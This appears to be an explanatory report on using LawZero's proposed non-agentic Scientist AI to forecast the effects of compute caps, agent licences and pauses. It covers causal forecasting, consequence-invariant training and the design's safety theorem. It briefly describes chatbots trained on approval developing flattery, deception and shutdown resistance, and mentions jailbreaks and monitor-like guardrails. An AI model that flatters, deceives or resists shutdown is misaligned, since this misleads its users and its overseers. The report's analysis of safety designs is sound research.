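# Forecasting the effects of AI regulation with a non-agentic predictor

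## What a policy-conditional forecast is and what a Scientist AI is

A policy-conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely some outcome is if a government adopts a particular policy. Economists make such forecasts for tax bills, and epidemiologists make them for vaccination programmes. In the debate over advanced AI, the public often sees a single overall probability of disaster that isn't tied to any policy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from creating superintelligent AI above 10%.

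Suppose a legislator has to vote on a legal limit on computing power for AI, and an adviser tells her that AI carries a 5% risk of disaster. A 5% risk is reason enough to spend time on the subject, which a 0.005% risk might not be, but she can't tell from it whether the limit would lower the risk to 1%, leave it unchanged, or raise it by driving the work to another country. The figure also depends on a guess about her own vote, because any single estimate of the risk assumes something about which laws will pass.

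The limit she is considering is a compute cap, a legal ceiling on the computation used to train an AI model or on the total computing power available for AI. An agent licence would require developers to get official permission before building or releasing an AI system that acts on its own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a US Senate bill that would require approval before the release of advanced models in general. A development pause would stop developers from building more capable AI, either for a set time or until they meet set conditions. A fourth option is to pass no new law, and it needs a forecast as much as the others do.

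A helpful adviser on the vote would give a separate estimate for each option and have no stake in the choice. The case for using a Scientist AI starts from the fact that human advisers on AI policy often work for someone with a stake, and current AI models come from companies that the laws would regulate.

### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, proposed it with colleagues in early 2025. That June, he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it. In an interview recorded in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin compared it to a weather model, which forecasts rain but has no preference between rain and sunshine, and Bengio accepted the comparison.

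Current chatbots learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards for answers that people approve of. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), this training can produce unintended goals, which can lead to flattery, deception and resistance to being shut down. Flattery alone would make a policy forecast unreliable, because a model trained to please might well tell a bill's sponsor that the bill will work and its opponent that it won't.

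LawZero's design tries to remove these pressures in both the data and the training signal. In the data, a step called contextualization attaches a source to every claim. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth. The system takes it as an observation that Ptolemy wrote this, but treats the claim itself, which is false, as an open question to settle by weighing all the evidence. Similarly, in a debate on AI law, a trade group's testimony that a cap would ruin the industry would enter the data as something the group said on a certain date. The system would treat it as evidence about the group, and only indirectly about the cap.

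Training must not reward the system for the effects of its answers on the world. This is called consequence-invariant training, and the design papers set detailed requirements for it. For example, if a forecast of disaster frightened a parliament into acting, training would not reinforce that kind of forecast for having that effect, and it would not reinforce a reassuring forecast because it kept a funder happy.

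The system's predictor takes a question, with any conditions the user wants to assume, and returns a probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The predictor's target is a posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from starting with broad assumptions and updating them on a fixed body of data. Another component, which Fornasiere and colleagues call the generator, proposes hypotheses and lines of argument for the predictor to score, so a forecast can come with reasons that a reader can inspect. The scaffold, an ordinary program around these components, controls which answers the system releases. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

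Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its forecasts reflect what the data and starting assumptions support, regardless of the consequences of making those forecasts. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are thin or the assumptions are bad, and their safety argument doesn't cover such mistakes. Data are normally thin for a law that no country has ever passed. Using a predictor with no stake in the outcome therefore removes one reason to distrust a forecast about a development pause, but the lack of data remains another.

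The design also limits what the legislator could ask, because the predictor works only on statements that are definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues give rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 as a valid subject and "Red is the best color" as an invalid one. By the same rule, "Congress should cap compute" would be invalid, but a statement that a specific kind of disaster happens before a specific date would be valid. The legislator could learn what a cap would probably do, but she would still have to decide for herself whether the result was worth the drawbacks.

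Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that users of a public version should not be able to ask about the behaviour of agents, so that nobody can find out, for example, how an expert chemist would make LSD. Read literally, this rule would block most questions about AI regulation, because the effect of a compute cap depends on how companies and foreign governments respond. A legislature would presumably need a less restricted version. The 2025 proposal would also have the system withhold predictions that influence the world in ways that violate ethical guidelines, such as by influencing elections. A forecast given to a legislator the day before a vote is meant to influence the vote, so the guidelines would need a rule that allows it.

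As of early December 2026, there is no working system to try any of this on. The July 2026 paper is a formal argument that rests on stated assumptions. It lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm, and LawZero describes the experiments that would test the assumptions as proposals. According to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), LawZero had about 40 staff in July and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Since then, NVIDIA has donated computing power for what LawZero (2026) called training and evaluating core components at scale. In September, the Canadian and German governments announced C$300 million in backing, which will also pay for a Berlin office, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), though LawZero describes the commitment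 as "up to" that sum.

LawZero's published results lag behind its funding. In late November its *Research* page listed papers including the 2025 proposal, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and an experiment on whether existing language models can tell that someone has disturbed their internal activations. It listed no paper that presented or measured a prototype of the Scientist AI. Be Giant's admiring article of 10 November, *How to keep AI in check?*, gives the most recent date for a demonstration, reporting that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. Wiblin's introduction to the interview mentions critics who think that frontier AI is moving too fast, and costs too much to match, for the Scientist AI to arrive in time to matter. Their worry applies with some force to forecasting the effects of AI laws, since legislatures are already drafting them.

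The products due in 2027 will first serve as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an action proposed by another AI system and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They are not policy forecasters either. The 2025 proposal names three uses: speeding up scientific research, guarding against unsafe AI agents, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely. Bengio's *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* gives essentially the same three, and neither list includes forecasting the effects of AI laws.

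The general idea of using such a system to judge policies comes from LawZero itself. Fornasiere and colleagues include "Will implementing this policy decrease carbon emissions?" in a list of questions it could evaluate impartially, alongside questions about spacecraft and lung disease. Bengio and colleagues list forecasting as a use for an honest predictor but don't specify which forecasts. This report extrapolates from these remarks to a predictor that forecasts the effects of compute caps, agent licences and pauses. Legislators would receive these forecasts side by side instead of one risk figure. In the Wiblin interview, Bengio argues for a treaty on advanced AI, but he presents the Scientist AI as a technique that signatories might use to develop AI safely, not as a way to choose between treaties.

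This extrapolation has some basis. A guardrail already has to compare the chance of harm if an AI agent acts with the chance if it doesn't, and a question about a law has the same form, with the law in place of the agent's action. But the question about the law is much harder. Predicting whether a piece of code will delete a database means looking only a few seconds ahead, and there are many similar cases. The effects of a compute cap would unfold over years and depend on the decisions of people trying to get around it.

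### Four kinds of forecast

We must specify exactly which number the legislator needs before asking whether any system could produce such forecasts. Four quantities could be called "the risk", and for the compute cap they are as follows.

- An *unconditional forecast* is the probability of disaster averaged over whatever policies may be in force, written P(disaster).
- An *observational conditional forecast* is the probability of disaster given the news that a cap passed, written P(disaster | cap).
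- An *intervention forecast* is the probability of disaster if a cap were in place whatever else is true, written P(disaster | do(cap)).
- A *counterfactual forecast* concerns a case that has already played out. It estimates what would have happened in that same case under a different policy.

Ordinary English doesn't clearly distinguish observational forecasts from intervention forecasts. "How likely is a disaster if the cap passes?" can be a question about what the cap's passing would reveal about the world or about what effect the cap would have. The notation do(cap), which comes from the study of causal models, marks the second meaning.

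An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the danger from AI is high with probability 0.3 and low otherwise. Legislators can see some of the warning signs, so a cap passes with probability 0.8 if the danger is high and 0.1 if it is low. The cap halves the chance of disaster, from 0.20 to 0.10 if the danger is high and from 0.02 to 0.01 if it is low. That gives four possible situations.

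| Danger | Cap | Probability of the situation | Chance of disaster in it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Passes | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.0240 |
| High | Fails | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.0120 |
| Low | Passes | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
| Low | Fails | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.0126 |

The last column adds up to 0.0493, so the unconditional forecast is 4.9%, close to the 5% that the adviser reported. If the cap instead had no effect, and the chance of disaster were about 13.3% when danger is high and 1.3% when it is low, the unconditional forecast would again be 4.9%. This forecast cannot guide the vote because it is the same whether the law halves the risk or has no effect.

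The observational forecasts are worse, although they look more useful. A cap passes in 31% of cases (0.24 + 0.07), and those cases contribute 0.0247 to the total risk, so the probability of disaster given a cap is 0.0247 / 0.31, or 8.0%. No cap passes in the other 69%, which contribute 0.0246, so the probability of disaster given no cap is 0.0246 / 0.69, or 3.6%. Disaster is more than twice as likely where a cap has passed, and a legislator who mistook that difference for the effect of the law would vote against it.

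The numbers come out this way because high danger makes disaster more likely and also produces the alarming evidence that leads to caps. Learning that a cap has passed therefore raises the probability that danger is high from 30% to 77% (0.24 / 0.31), while learning that it has failed lowers that probability to 9%. The difference between 8.0% and 3.6% mostly reflects the difference between dangerous and safe worlds, which hides the cap's benefit within each kind of world.

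For the intervention forecast, the cap is imposed by assumption, and its presence says nothing about the danger. The probability of high danger stays at 0.3 in both calculations:

P(disaster | do(cap)) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037

P(disaster | do(no cap)) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074

The risk is 3.7% with a cap and 7.4% without one, so the cap halves the risk, as the example stipulated. The only change from the observational calculation is the weight on high danger, which was 0.77 with a cap and 0.09 without one and is now 0.3 for both. The legislator needs these two risk estimates to weigh the cap's reduction of 3.7 percentage points against its drawbacks.

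The confusion is hard to catch because the observational forecasts are correct. Across many worlds like the one in the example, disaster would follow in 8.0% of cases where a cap passed and 3.6% of cases where it did not. A forecaster who always gave those figures would have an excellent record for accuracy but would still mislead anyone who used them to choose a policy.

The error can also make a law look more effective than it is. If caps passed mainly in countries where developers were already cautious, disasters would be rare under caps partly because of that caution, and observational forecasts would overstate the cap's benefit. A legislator who knows only that an observational forecast is biased cannot simply discount the number, because the bias could be in either direction.

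If the adviser in the example knew that danger was high, the observational and intervention forecasts would agree, at 10% with a cap and 20% without. They would also agree if the adviser knew that danger was low. They differ only because the law's passing carries information about the danger that the forecaster lacks. A predictor with enough data could ignore the distinction only if the data covered everything that influences both the law and the outcome. In the example, the only such factor is the danger, which is either high or low, but a real vote on AI has many, including classified briefings and private warnings from company staff that may never enter any dataset.

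The counterfactual forecast applies once a law is in force. Suppose the cap passed, some years have gone by without a disaster, and opponents want to repeal it as a burden that achieved nothing. If we assume the cap never causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, we can calculate the chance that it prevented one. The probability that the cap passes and no disaster follows is 0.31 − 0.0247 = 0.2853. The probability that the cap passes and averts a disaster is 0.24 × (0.20 − 0.10) + 0.07 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.0247. Dividing the second by the first gives an 8.7% chance that the cap prevented a disaster in this case.

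But the cap might prevent some disasters and cause others, for example by pushing training runs into hidden facilities. In the extreme case, it prevents every disaster that would have happened without it and causes different ones. The intervention forecasts remain 3.7% and 7.4% because the totals are the same, but the chance that the cap prevented a disaster in this case rises to 17.3%. Both answers fit every probability in the example. Choosing between them requires knowing how the cap works in individual cases, which counting how often disasters follow caps cannot show, however many cases are counted.

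## What the design papers say about answering "what if this law passed?"

Counting past cases cannot show a legislator how a compute cap works, so a useful predictor needs some account of causes. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor average over causal models, which are explicit descriptions of what causes what. The paper has no worked example about a law, but the question "disaster by 2032, do(compute cap)" fits the format closely enough to follow it through the design, up to a stage that the authors built only for other kinds of questions.

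### From the question to a probability

The predictor Q takes a context x and a statement y, and outputs Q(y | x), the probability of y assuming x. Both x and y have to be precise. Here y might be "an AI system causes at least 10,000 deaths in a single event before 1 January 2032", and x has to specify the cap's start date, territory and threshold. The legislator also has to choose whether to assume in x that Congress has enacted the cap or that developers obey it. Assuming obedience would leave out evasion, which is much of what she needs to know about.

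The evidence is a dataset Dₙ of n records. A record counts as a factual observation if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Any other record is a sourced claim, which the paper calls a communication act. Almost everything that people know about AI regulation would enter the dataset as sourced claims. A data centre's metered electricity use could count as a factual observation, but a developer's account of how much computation it used, an inspector's report and an economist's estimate would all be claims.

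To infer facts from claims, the system must include the truth of each claim among the possible explanations for why it was made. One explanation for the trade group's testimony is that a cap would ruin the industry. Another is that the group's members would lose money and would have testified the same way regardless. The authors expect factual explanations to prevail as data accumulate, because one fact can account for testimony, layoffs and share prices at once. They present this as an assumption for experiments to test. It seems weaker in a policy dispute where all the witnesses on one side are paid by the same source, since a single motive can then explain all their testimony just as simply.

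These explanations fit together in a causal model W, which has an equation for every statement the system can consider:

v = f(pa, η)

Here v is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, pa stands for the values of its direct causes (its "parents"), η is random noise, and f is the mechanism that produces v from pa and η. If the statement is "Developer D moves its largest training runs abroad", the parents might be whether the cap is in force and whether D has foreign data centres. In a standard causal model, do(cap) means deleting the equation that determines whether the cap passes, setting the cap to 1, and leaving every other equation unchanged.

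The system doesn't know which causal model is right. It starts with a prior P₀, a set of starting probabilities, and updates on the data:

Pₙ(W) ∝ P₀(W) × P₀(Dₙ | W)

The left side is the posterior weight of model W after n records, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P₀(W) is the weight the model had at the start, and P₀(Dₙ | W) is how probable the model makes the records. Shorter models start with more weight. In the 2025 proposal, each extra bit of description halves a model's prior weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The ideal forecast then averages the predictions of all the models:

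Pₙ(disaster | do(cap)) = Σ Pₙ(W) × P(disaster | W, do(cap))

The sum Σ runs over the candidate models, assuming for simplicity that exactly one of them is right. The weights are Pₙ(W) rather than Pₙ(W | cap), so the cap does not count as evidence of danger in the forecast.

Suppose only two models are consistent with the data. In the deterrence model, a cap cuts the chance of disaster from 6% to 2%. In the evasion model, a cap drives training into hidden facilities and raises the chance from 6% to 9%. The data are four times as probable under the evasion model, but that model may take a few more bits to describe, and the forecast depends on how many more it takes.

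| Extra bits to describe evasion | Starting odds, deterrence to evasion | Odds after the data | Forecast with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4.3% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 7.6% |

Without a cap the forecast is 6% in every row. The same evidence therefore supports the cap in the first two rows and counts against it in the last. The rows differ only in the language used to write the models down, which determines the models' lengths. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about it. With enough data, the choice would hardly matter. If the records favoured evasion by 4,000 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, every row would give 8.9% or 9.0%. But evidence that strong is unlikely for a kind of law with hardly any track record.

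No computer can add up every possible causal model, so the design includes a component called the Explainer, which proposes a few sets of hidden statements that seem relevant. For the cap, these might include "China enforces a matching cap", "inspectors can detect hidden data centres" and "developers find training methods that need a tenth of the computation". The predictor draws a true or false value for each statement according to its own probabilities, estimates the risk in each resulting scenario, and averages. In symbols, this comes to roughly

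Q(disaster | do(cap)) ≈ (1/K) × Σ Q(disaster | zₖ, do(cap))

where K is the number of scenarios and zₖ is the k-th one, with its hidden statements marked true or false. The user can inspect the scenarios along with the result. The Explainer has no authority over what is true, but it does affect the answer, because a possibility that it never proposes may be missing from the average. The 2025 proposal compares the search for good theories to finding mountains with nothing but an altimeter, which gives the height of the spot underfoot and no view of the next peak. Its partial remedy is to feed in every theory that human scientists have already proposed. A surprising way around a compute cap may not be among them.

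The legislator gets back one probability and could also ask how reliable it is. Bengio (2025) describes how in a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Whether a disaster will happen is uncertain, but the statement "the posterior probability of disaster is between 3% and 5%" is already true or false given the data, so the system can learn to classify such statements with confidence. The July 2026 paper adds a margin δ for the predictor's error. If Q's answer lies between 3% + δ and 5% − δ, then the posterior very probably lies between 3% and 5%.

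A legislator could easily misread that interval. It measures how closely the predictor has approximated the posterior, and more computing power narrows it. In the middle row of the table, a perfect predictor would report 4.3% with no margin, even though the risk is 2% under one surviving model and 9% under the other. She would learn more from those two figures and the odds between the models than from the interval.

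### From released answers to laws

The July 2026 paper does not ask for any of this to work on laws. Its Requirement 3.28 demands correct answers to intervention questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(A = q))

where A is the answer that the system releases to some question and q is the number it releases. The authors want the predictor to anticipate what its own forecasts will set off, which is a separate problem from anticipating what a law will set off. Moving from released answers to laws is an extension. It's a natural one, since the same causal equations would serve for both, and the 2025 proposal expects causal models to support hypothetical questions in general.

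The extension would need its own training, though. For released answers, Bengio and colleagues suggest generating practice questions from pieces of sampled causal models. They also suggest setting up toy situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. Laws would need equivalent training data, perhaps from policies that governments introduced by lottery or in some regions before others.

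The mathematics is unfinished too. The paper defines a language containing every statement that can serve as context, but acknowledges in Remark 3.30 that the language does not include do(...). It sketches a repair, which turns an intervention into an ordinary condition on a variable that records how outcomes would respond, and leaves the rigorous version for later. For now, a legislator can use "the cap passes" as context but not, strictly speaking, do(the cap passes). She would therefore get an observational forecast, when she needs to know what passing the cap would cause.

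One rule from the paper would make a good test of any extension. An intervention on a released answer may change the probabilities the predictor gives to future events, but never those it gives to past events. So a tester could ask how likely it is that AI was already highly dangerous in 2026, first with no context and then with do(cap). The two answers should match. If the second is higher, the predictor is using the cap as evidence of how dangerous AI already was.

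### Why training should not favour a law

Training minimizes an objective J, which measures how far the predictor is from the posterior:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

The prior and the data therefore determine a single best set of answers before anyone asks about a cap. Requirement 3.36 forbids rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers, including effects that people only expect or hope for.

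Under this rule, developers who saved two versions of a predictor could not choose the one whose forecasts had proved more accurate after release, because a predictor can also become more accurate by pushing events toward what it forecast. Developers may still add results that arrive after release to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records.

The authors also state the rule mathematically, using relabellings σ of possible futures that leave the past alone and preserve every prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin flips. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ, where σQ is the predictor Q with its questions relabelled in the same way. The training updates must have the same symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, a point moves left or right at random along a line, and released predictions influence each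 step. A predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right can't steer the point to a chosen spot on the right, because any pull it exerts on one side has a mirror image on the other. It could still steer the point to the centre, which swapping left and right leaves in place.

Swapping a world with a compute cap for one without would change how companies and governments behave afterwards, so a relabelling that preserves every probability almost certainly can't exchange the two. The mathematical version therefore doesn't guarantee even-handedness between a cap and no cap. The legislator is protected by the simpler fact that training never rewards the predictor for bringing about either outcome. The researchers acknowledge that the mathematical version is hard to verify by watching a predictor's outputs, and that its exact relation to the plain rule still needs work.

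The data could still bias a predictor trained this way toward a law. If the dataset held every industry submission on compute caps and few from anyone else, recording them all as claims would reduce the bias but might not remove it. The safety argument assumes that the prior and the dataset are neutral, and it does not cover deliberate tampering with either.

### What the safety theorem bounds

Training involves chance, so it could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of that:

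P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To apply it, the designers first choose a harmful event H. The scaffold measures the harm an answer would add by how much it would raise the log-odds of H, which are log(p / (1 − p)) if H has probability p. A predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that get through the scaffold raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit over the whole period of use. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with about the same value of J. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

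R should be small if the harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm requires it to let through 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

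For a legislature, however, one wrong number on one bill might be enough to pass a harmful law or defeat a good one, and a predictor can get one number wrong without any coordination. The theorem is about harms that require many errors or very large ones, not about ordinary mistakes. It would be relevant to a predictor that skewed hundreds of forecasts over several years and so weakened AI law in general. It does not limit the chance that the figure for this particular cap is wrong.

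The scaffold's screening also suits legislatures poorly because it is designed as if withholding an answer were the cautious choice. Legislatures vote with or without a forecast, so withholding one could let a bad law pass. The authors say that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis.

No one can yet calculate the bound, because C and R are not directly computable in practice. The paper proposes training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar values of J. Finding many would show that R is too large, but R could still be too large even if the search found none.

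### Assumptions that new laws strain

The accuracy of the forecasts depends on a separate argument, and its assumptions are easier to accept for physics than for legislation.

Requirement 3.11 is that at least one candidate causal model is correct, meaning that assuming the model yields the true probabilities. The paper's justification is that a model may use any mathematics or computer code, of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific theory. This is easy to accept but doesn't help much, because a correct model of a compute cap would have to describe how a handful of companies and governments respond to it. Such a model would probably be long, and the prior penalizes length, so the model could have almost no weight until data raised it.

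Requirement 3.32 is that every future variable shares its mechanism with some past variable. The justification is that causal laws do not change over time. But there has never been a worldwide AI pause, so a forecaster would have to break the pause into parts that do have precedents. Company compliance with the pause might have the same mechanism as past compliance with export controls, and government cheating might have the same mechanism as past cheating on arms treaties. The requirement guarantees that a suitable precedent exists, but not that the predictor can identify it. A secret training run might resemble a secret uranium plant, or it might be closer to tax evasion. These comparisons give different forecasts, and it could take an actual pause to show which is right.

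The requirement arguably holds trivially, since companies and governments consist of atoms that would obey the same physics during a pause, but this doesn't help anyone forecast. As the 2025 proposal explains, predicting the behaviour of large molecules from quantum physics takes too much computation, so scientists use chemistry, and biology for larger systems. Those theories are approximate and hold only within some domain. Forecasts about a pause would likewise rely on approximate theories of politics and business, and a worldwide pause may well lie outside the domain where those theories hold.

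Requirement 3.16 concerns the data:

I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W) as n → ∞

I measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and O stands for everything that is observable in principle. The requirement is that, as records accumulate, they eventually provide as much information about the right causal model as observation ever could. This only has to hold in the limit, but the legislator needs a number before the vote. The requirement also covers only what observation could reveal, and the paper classes the intentions and beliefs of agents as unobservable. That would include a government's intention to cheat on a cap, which is one of the things a forecaster would most like to know. If two models of the cap agree about everything observable, the requirement can be fully met even though the data never distinguish between them.

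Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the dataset contains enough information to assess hazards correctly. Their safety results compare the predictor with the posterior, not with the real world. Their accuracy results assume that, given enough computing power, the predictor converges to the posterior on most of the questions users ask. These results also require unlimited data for the posterior to converge to the truth.

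Even then, rare kinds of question may get overconfident answers. The paper compares this to well-established scientific theories that failed when experiments reached untested conditions. A law without precedent is such a condition. The paper also doesn't cover misuse, hostile queries or interactions among several predictors, and it only partly addresses knowledge that a network holds but doesn't express.

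If the design works as intended, thin data will produce causal models that differ about the cap, and the legislator will be able to see where they differ and therefore what remains uncertain. Human advisers often don't provide that. For now, though, the available measurements of how well AI forecasts policy effects come from ordinary language models.

### Laws with no chance of passing

Conditional probability is a ratio:

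P(disaster | law) = P(disaster and law) / P(law)

If the probability of the law is zero, the fraction becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 proposal that any answer would then satisfy the training objective, much as any conclusion follows from a contradiction in logic. Their main worry is that if 1% and 99% are equally acceptable answers, something other than the evidence has to determine which one the predictor gives, and that could be a hidden goal.

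Few laws have a probability of exactly zero. A draft law has zero probability if it contradicts itself, for example by banning all training runs above a threshold while requiring the army to carry one out. It also has zero probability if it contradicts what has already happened, as a US cap in force since 2020 would.

A worldwide pause starting next month is possible but very unlikely, which makes the risk of disaster given a pause hard to estimate. Suppose the probability of the pause is one in a million, and the risk of disaster given the pause is 4%. The probability of both is then 0.00000004. Because this number is divided by the probability of the pause, an error of one in ten million in estimating it would shift the answer by 10 percentage points. The few worlds in which such a pause happens would also be unusual, since in many of them a disaster would already have begun.

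The 2025 proposal suggests rejecting questions whose premise has a probability below some small threshold, especially if a wrong answer could do harm. A legislature would then get forecasts for modest bills but not for drastic ones. Members might think experts had dismissed the drastic options, when the questions had been rejected because the bills seemed unlikely to pass.

Intervention forecasts avoid dividing by the probability that the law passes, because do(pause) assumes the pause is in place. A causal model can then give an answer as long as its equations cover what follows. But there are no records of those equations operating under a worldwide pause, so the answer depends on the prior, as it did in the table, where the lengths of two descriptions decided whether the cap looked good or bad. A very precise figure for a very implausible law should be treated with suspicion whichever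 method produced it. Using do() also doesn't help with the self-contradictory draft, because no consistent world contains it.

### The line between predictor and agent

Critics object that the papers separate predicting from acting too sharply. The 2025 proposal contrasts a chess program, which has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that only learns to label data accurately. Critics reply that someone could train a classifier to label chess moves by quality and then play whichever move got the best label, so that the classifier would be playing chess with nothing inside it changed. Similarly, a system that rates laws by their risk of disaster could end up determining which laws pass, if lawmakers always enacted the one it rated safest.

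The 2025 proposal treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. It aims for a predictor with a great deal of intelligence, very little ability to act, and no goal-directedness. It also warns that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. The July 2026 paper therefore claims only that the predictor is not an agent, and it accepts that a larger system containing the predictor may be one.

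A narrower distinction between an adviser and a predictor is still useful, and it depends on the predictor being honest. Suppose a legislature was known to do the opposite of whatever its advisers recommended. An adviser who wanted a cap would start arguing against one, but an honest predictor's forecast under do(cap) would stay the same, because the legislature's contrariness doesn't change what a cap would do once it is in place.

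The critics' harder objection is that a capable enough system will form hypotheses about itself, and that systematic errors in its model of the world could work like goals even if nobody intended them. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, and that errors coordinated enough to serve a goal should be extremely rare. The second claim depends on the theorem's C and R being small, and nobody has measured either.

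### Automated search over draft laws

A legislature could hand over its choice without changing anything in the predictor. Imagine a program that writes 10,000 draft caps with different thresholds, exemptions and penalties, gets a forecast for each, and prints the best one:

chosen law = the draft ℓ with the lowest Q(disaster | do(ℓ))

The predictor still only answers questions, but the program around it searches a long list of options for the one that minimizes some quantity, so the combined system chooses a law.

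Bengio accepts that this can happen and plans to use it. In his April interview with Wiblin, published by 80,000 Hours, he says of an honest predictor that "you can actually just produce a policy out of it" by asking which actions would achieve a goal. "Policy" here is the AI term for a rule that selects actions, but a search over draft laws would also produce a public policy.

Searching also magnifies the predictor's errors. Suppose every draft would actually leave the risk at 5%, and the forecasts have independent random errors with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lowest of four forecasts would then average about 4.5%, and the lowest of 10,000 about 3.1%. With 10,000 drafts, the program would present a useless law as one that removes more than a third of the risk.

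Some drafts would also win because of the question's wording. It covered only disasters before 1 January 2032, so a law that just delayed the disaster until that February would score extremely well.

In the same interview, Bengio calls this problem over-optimization and likens it to jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. A good enough search could find the proposals that the predictor is wrong about. He proposes that the system estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions where the estimated reliability is low. If those estimates cover only the difference between the predictor and the posterior, they would miss a proposal that exploits a gap in the data.

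Averaging over causal models should help more. According to the 2025 proposal, a search through a single overconfident model tends to find "false treasures", which exist only in the model. With averaging, a draft can't rank first because of one mistaken model unless that model has a lot of weight.

The July 2026 paper requires any selection outside the predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. A search could meet that requirement if legislators wrote down what the program should minimize and auditors could check it. But the written criterion would have to specify how much medical research, for example, is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk, a judgement the design otherwise leaves to the legislator. The paper also excludes the safety of agents built around the predictor from its scope, so its theorem would not cover the predictor and the search combined.

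A legislature could keep more control over the choice by having people draft a few options before anyone sees a forecast, and by publishing the forecasts for every draft that anyone tried. Publication would matter even if nobody wrote a program to search through drafts, because a lobbyist with access to the predictor could try 500 versions of a bill by hand and bring only the best-scoring one to the hearing.

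## Theory of forecasts that legislators read and act on

Publishing every forecast would make it harder for lobbyists to show only the figures they like, but people who read a forecast can change the outcome it describes. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic. A forecast of rapid spread leads to drastic public health measures, which slow the disease and make the forecast look wrong in hindsight. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when depositors hear that a bank will fail and rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts for a legislature are especially prone to both effects because legislators control one of the main causes of the outcome.

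Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. The sociologist Robert Merton took up the subject in 1948. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern by proving that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be right, as did Herbert Simon.

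The idea of the proof is easy to see for a single probability. Let g(p) be the probability that an event happens after a forecaster announces p. The forecaster needs a fixed point, a number for which g(p) = p. If g is continuous, its graph runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge without a break, so it has to meet the diagonal, and any p where it does is a correct public forecast. The proof shows that such a number exists but gives no practical way to find it. Perdomo and three colleagues revived the subject in 2020 under the name performative prediction, which treats the data a forecaster sees as partly caused by the forecasts.

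### When the vote depends on the forecast

The compute cap in the earlier example lowers the risk of disaster from 7.4% to 3.7%. In that example, legislators responded to warning signs they could see for themselves. Suppose instead that they pass the cap if the forecaster announces a risk above 5% and otherwise do nothing. Any forecast above 5% then leads to a risk of 3.7%, and any forecast of 5% or less leads to a risk of 7.4%. So no unconditional forecast is self-consistent, meaning still correct after people have read it and acted on it.

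The 1954 proof doesn't apply because the legislature's reaction isn't continuous. At 5% the graph drops from 7.4% to 3.7% without crossing the diagonal. It would cross if the legislature reacted gradually. If the chance of a cap rose steadily from zero at an announced risk of 4% to certainty at 6%, then announcing 5.2% would give the cap a 60% chance of passing and make the overall risk 5.2%. This forecast would be correct, but it only averages the risks with and without the cap, so a legislator couldn't use it to learn whether the cap works, as with the adviser's original 5%.

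Perdomo proves that a forecaster who randomizes can always be calibrated, even if a small change in the forecast abruptly changes how people react. In the cap example, the forecaster could announce 5.0% with probability 0.37 and 5.1% with probability 0.63. The average forecast and the average risk would then both be about 5.06%. The forecaster would pass any check too coarse to distinguish 5.0% from 5.1%, but the law would depend on a random draw.

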